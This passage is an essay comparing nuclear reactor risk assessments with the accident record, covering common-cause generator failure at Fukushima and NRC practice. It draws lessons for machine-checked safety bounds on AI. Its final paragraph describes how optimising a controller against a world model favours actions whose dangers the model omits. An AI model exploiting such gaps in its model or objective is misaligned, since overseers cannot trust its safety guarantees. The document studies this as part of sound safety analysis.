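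Some of the disagreement is about definitions. Raju includes an accident in France in 1969 that melted 50 kg of fuel, which may not be severe enough to count as core damage in an American assessment. Raju counts the three reactors at Fukushima separately because each contributed its own years of operation, which is right for estimating the average number of damaged cores. But one tsunami caused all three accidents, so they are weaker evidence about the rate than three unrelated accidents would be.

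Raju uses the accident record to test manufacturers' figures of 1 to 7 core-damage accidents per 10 million reactor-years. With a uniform prior and the same accident rate for every reactor, the probability that the rate is as low as 1 in 10 million is about 4 in 10²⁴, even if Fukushima is counted as one accident. This result isn't conclusive, because the manufacturers' figures are for new designs and the accidents happened in older ones. Raju also allows safety to improve exponentially over time and still finds the figures virtually impossible to reconcile with the record. This is a better argument, though a new design could be much safer than the trend implies.

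Assessments of operating plants are fairer to compare with the accident record. At the US average of 0.5 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number in 15,247 reactor-years is 0.76. The chance of three or more would be about 4%, and of six or more about 1 in 7,000. Whether the record seriously conflicts with the estimates therefore depends on which accidents count and whether a US average should be applied to other countries.

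### One tsunami and twelve generators

The tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 of the Fukushima plant's 13 backup diesel generators. Raju calculates that a naive assessment, assuming each generator fails independently with probability 0.1 in a given year, would have given a probability of about 1 in 100 billion that exactly 12 fail in the same year.

Suppose instead that a tsunami high enough to flood the generators arrives once in a thousand years. The probability is then at least 1 in 1,000, which is nearly 100 million times higher. Better data on individual generators would not have revealed the error, which was in how the calculation combined their failure probabilities.

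On average 1.3 generators fail per year. If nothing is known about how the failures depend on each other, 12 or more can fail together in at most 1.3/12, or about 11%, of years. The same failure rate for each generator is therefore compatible with such a joint failure happening anywhere from practically never to about once every nine years.

The 1975 study drew attention to common causes long before 2011, but an accurate risk estimate also requires a model that includes the right ones with the right frequencies. Siu and colleagues note that methods for some external hazards, such as tsunamis, are less mature than those for failures inside the plant.

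### The case for the assessments

After Fukushima, critics compared risk assessments with the accident record, and Siu and colleagues wrote partly in response. Their main objection is that a worldwide average treats all reactors as identical and unchanging. Estimates for US plants alone differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on design, location and operation, and operators have made many improvements since Three Mile Island. An average over all reactors therefore can't show that the estimate for one plant is wrong.

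Even if each estimate applies only to its own plant, the estimates can be tested as a group. If they are all right, the expected number of accidents is the sum of each plant's estimate times its years of operation, however much the plants differ. US reactors had run for about 3,840 reactor-years, so the average estimate implies 0.19 accidents and about a 17% chance of at least one. One happened, at Three Mile Island. Estimates from the 1990s were about twice as high, which would raise the chance to 32%. A proper test would use an estimate for each plant as it was in each year, but this rough version suggests that the American record is compatible with the American estimates. It is also compatible with much higher ones, because one accident is so little data.

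The parts of the calculation are easier to test than the total. NRC studies found that the component failure rates in risk assessments generally agreed with operating experience. For whole safety systems, the assessments agreed reasonably well with experience in four of the five types studied, and there were too few data to judge the fifth.

The assessments have also found weak points before they caused accidents. In the pressurised-water reactor that Rasmussen's team studied, the largest contributor to core melts was a problem with check valves, which Lewis and colleagues report the affected plants had already dealt with by 1978. Rasmussen's study also showed that small pipe breaks could matter more than the large ones that designers had concentrated on. Later assessments led the NRC to require in 1988 that plants be able to survive a complete loss of alternating-current power for a specified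 time. These decisions required a reasonable ranking of the dangers but not an accurate estimate of total risk. Comparing a plant's estimated risk before and after a change is also more reliable than estimating its total risk, because many of the same errors affect both estimates in the comparison.

In its decisions, the NRC considers compliance with its rules, safety margins, monitoring and defence in depth as well as the calculated frequency. Defence in depth means having several layers of protection in case one fails. If one layer is weaker than modelled, the others may still prevent an accident, although at Fukushima one event defeated several at once.

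### What carries over to machine-checked bounds

Machine-checked proofs would avoid some of the problems that Lewis and colleagues found in the 1975 study. They complained that its calculations were very hard to follow and that Rasmussen's team had carried uncertainties through them inconsistently. With a machine-checked bound, reviewers can concentrate on whether the assumptions are true. But a proof checker would accept the figure of 10⁻⁹ for the control rods if the proof assumed the square-root rule, and 1 in 100 billion for the generators if it assumed that they fail independently.

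A robust bound could drop that assumption and cover every possible dependence, which is close to what Lewis and colleagues recommended. But for the generators, this bound is 11% per year, which is too high to be useful. Lowering it requires finding out what could stop many generators at once. That takes knowledge of floods and fires that no proof technique supplies, so the completeness problem applies fully to robust bounds too.

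The comparison between calculated and observed accidents applies less directly to guaranteed-safe AI. The NRC asks analysts for realistic estimates and lets decision-makers add caution, so even a good assessment will sometimes be too low. A proved upper bound is supposed to be at least as high as the true probability. If the accident record were clearly worse than the bound, at least one assumption in the proof would be false.

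AI systems could build up an operating record much faster than reactors have. Ten thousand copies of a system would accumulate more operating time in under two years than the world's reactors have in total (15,247 reactor-years), though an error they share could affect every copy at once. The objection that Siu and colleagues make about reactors would also apply to each software update, because experience with the old version may be weak evidence about the new one.

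Omissions from the model may also be more dangerous for an AI system than for a reactor. Pumps fail for reasons unrelated to what the fault tree leaves out, but a search for the controller that performs best in a world model will tend to favour actions whose dangers the model omits, because those actions look better than they are.
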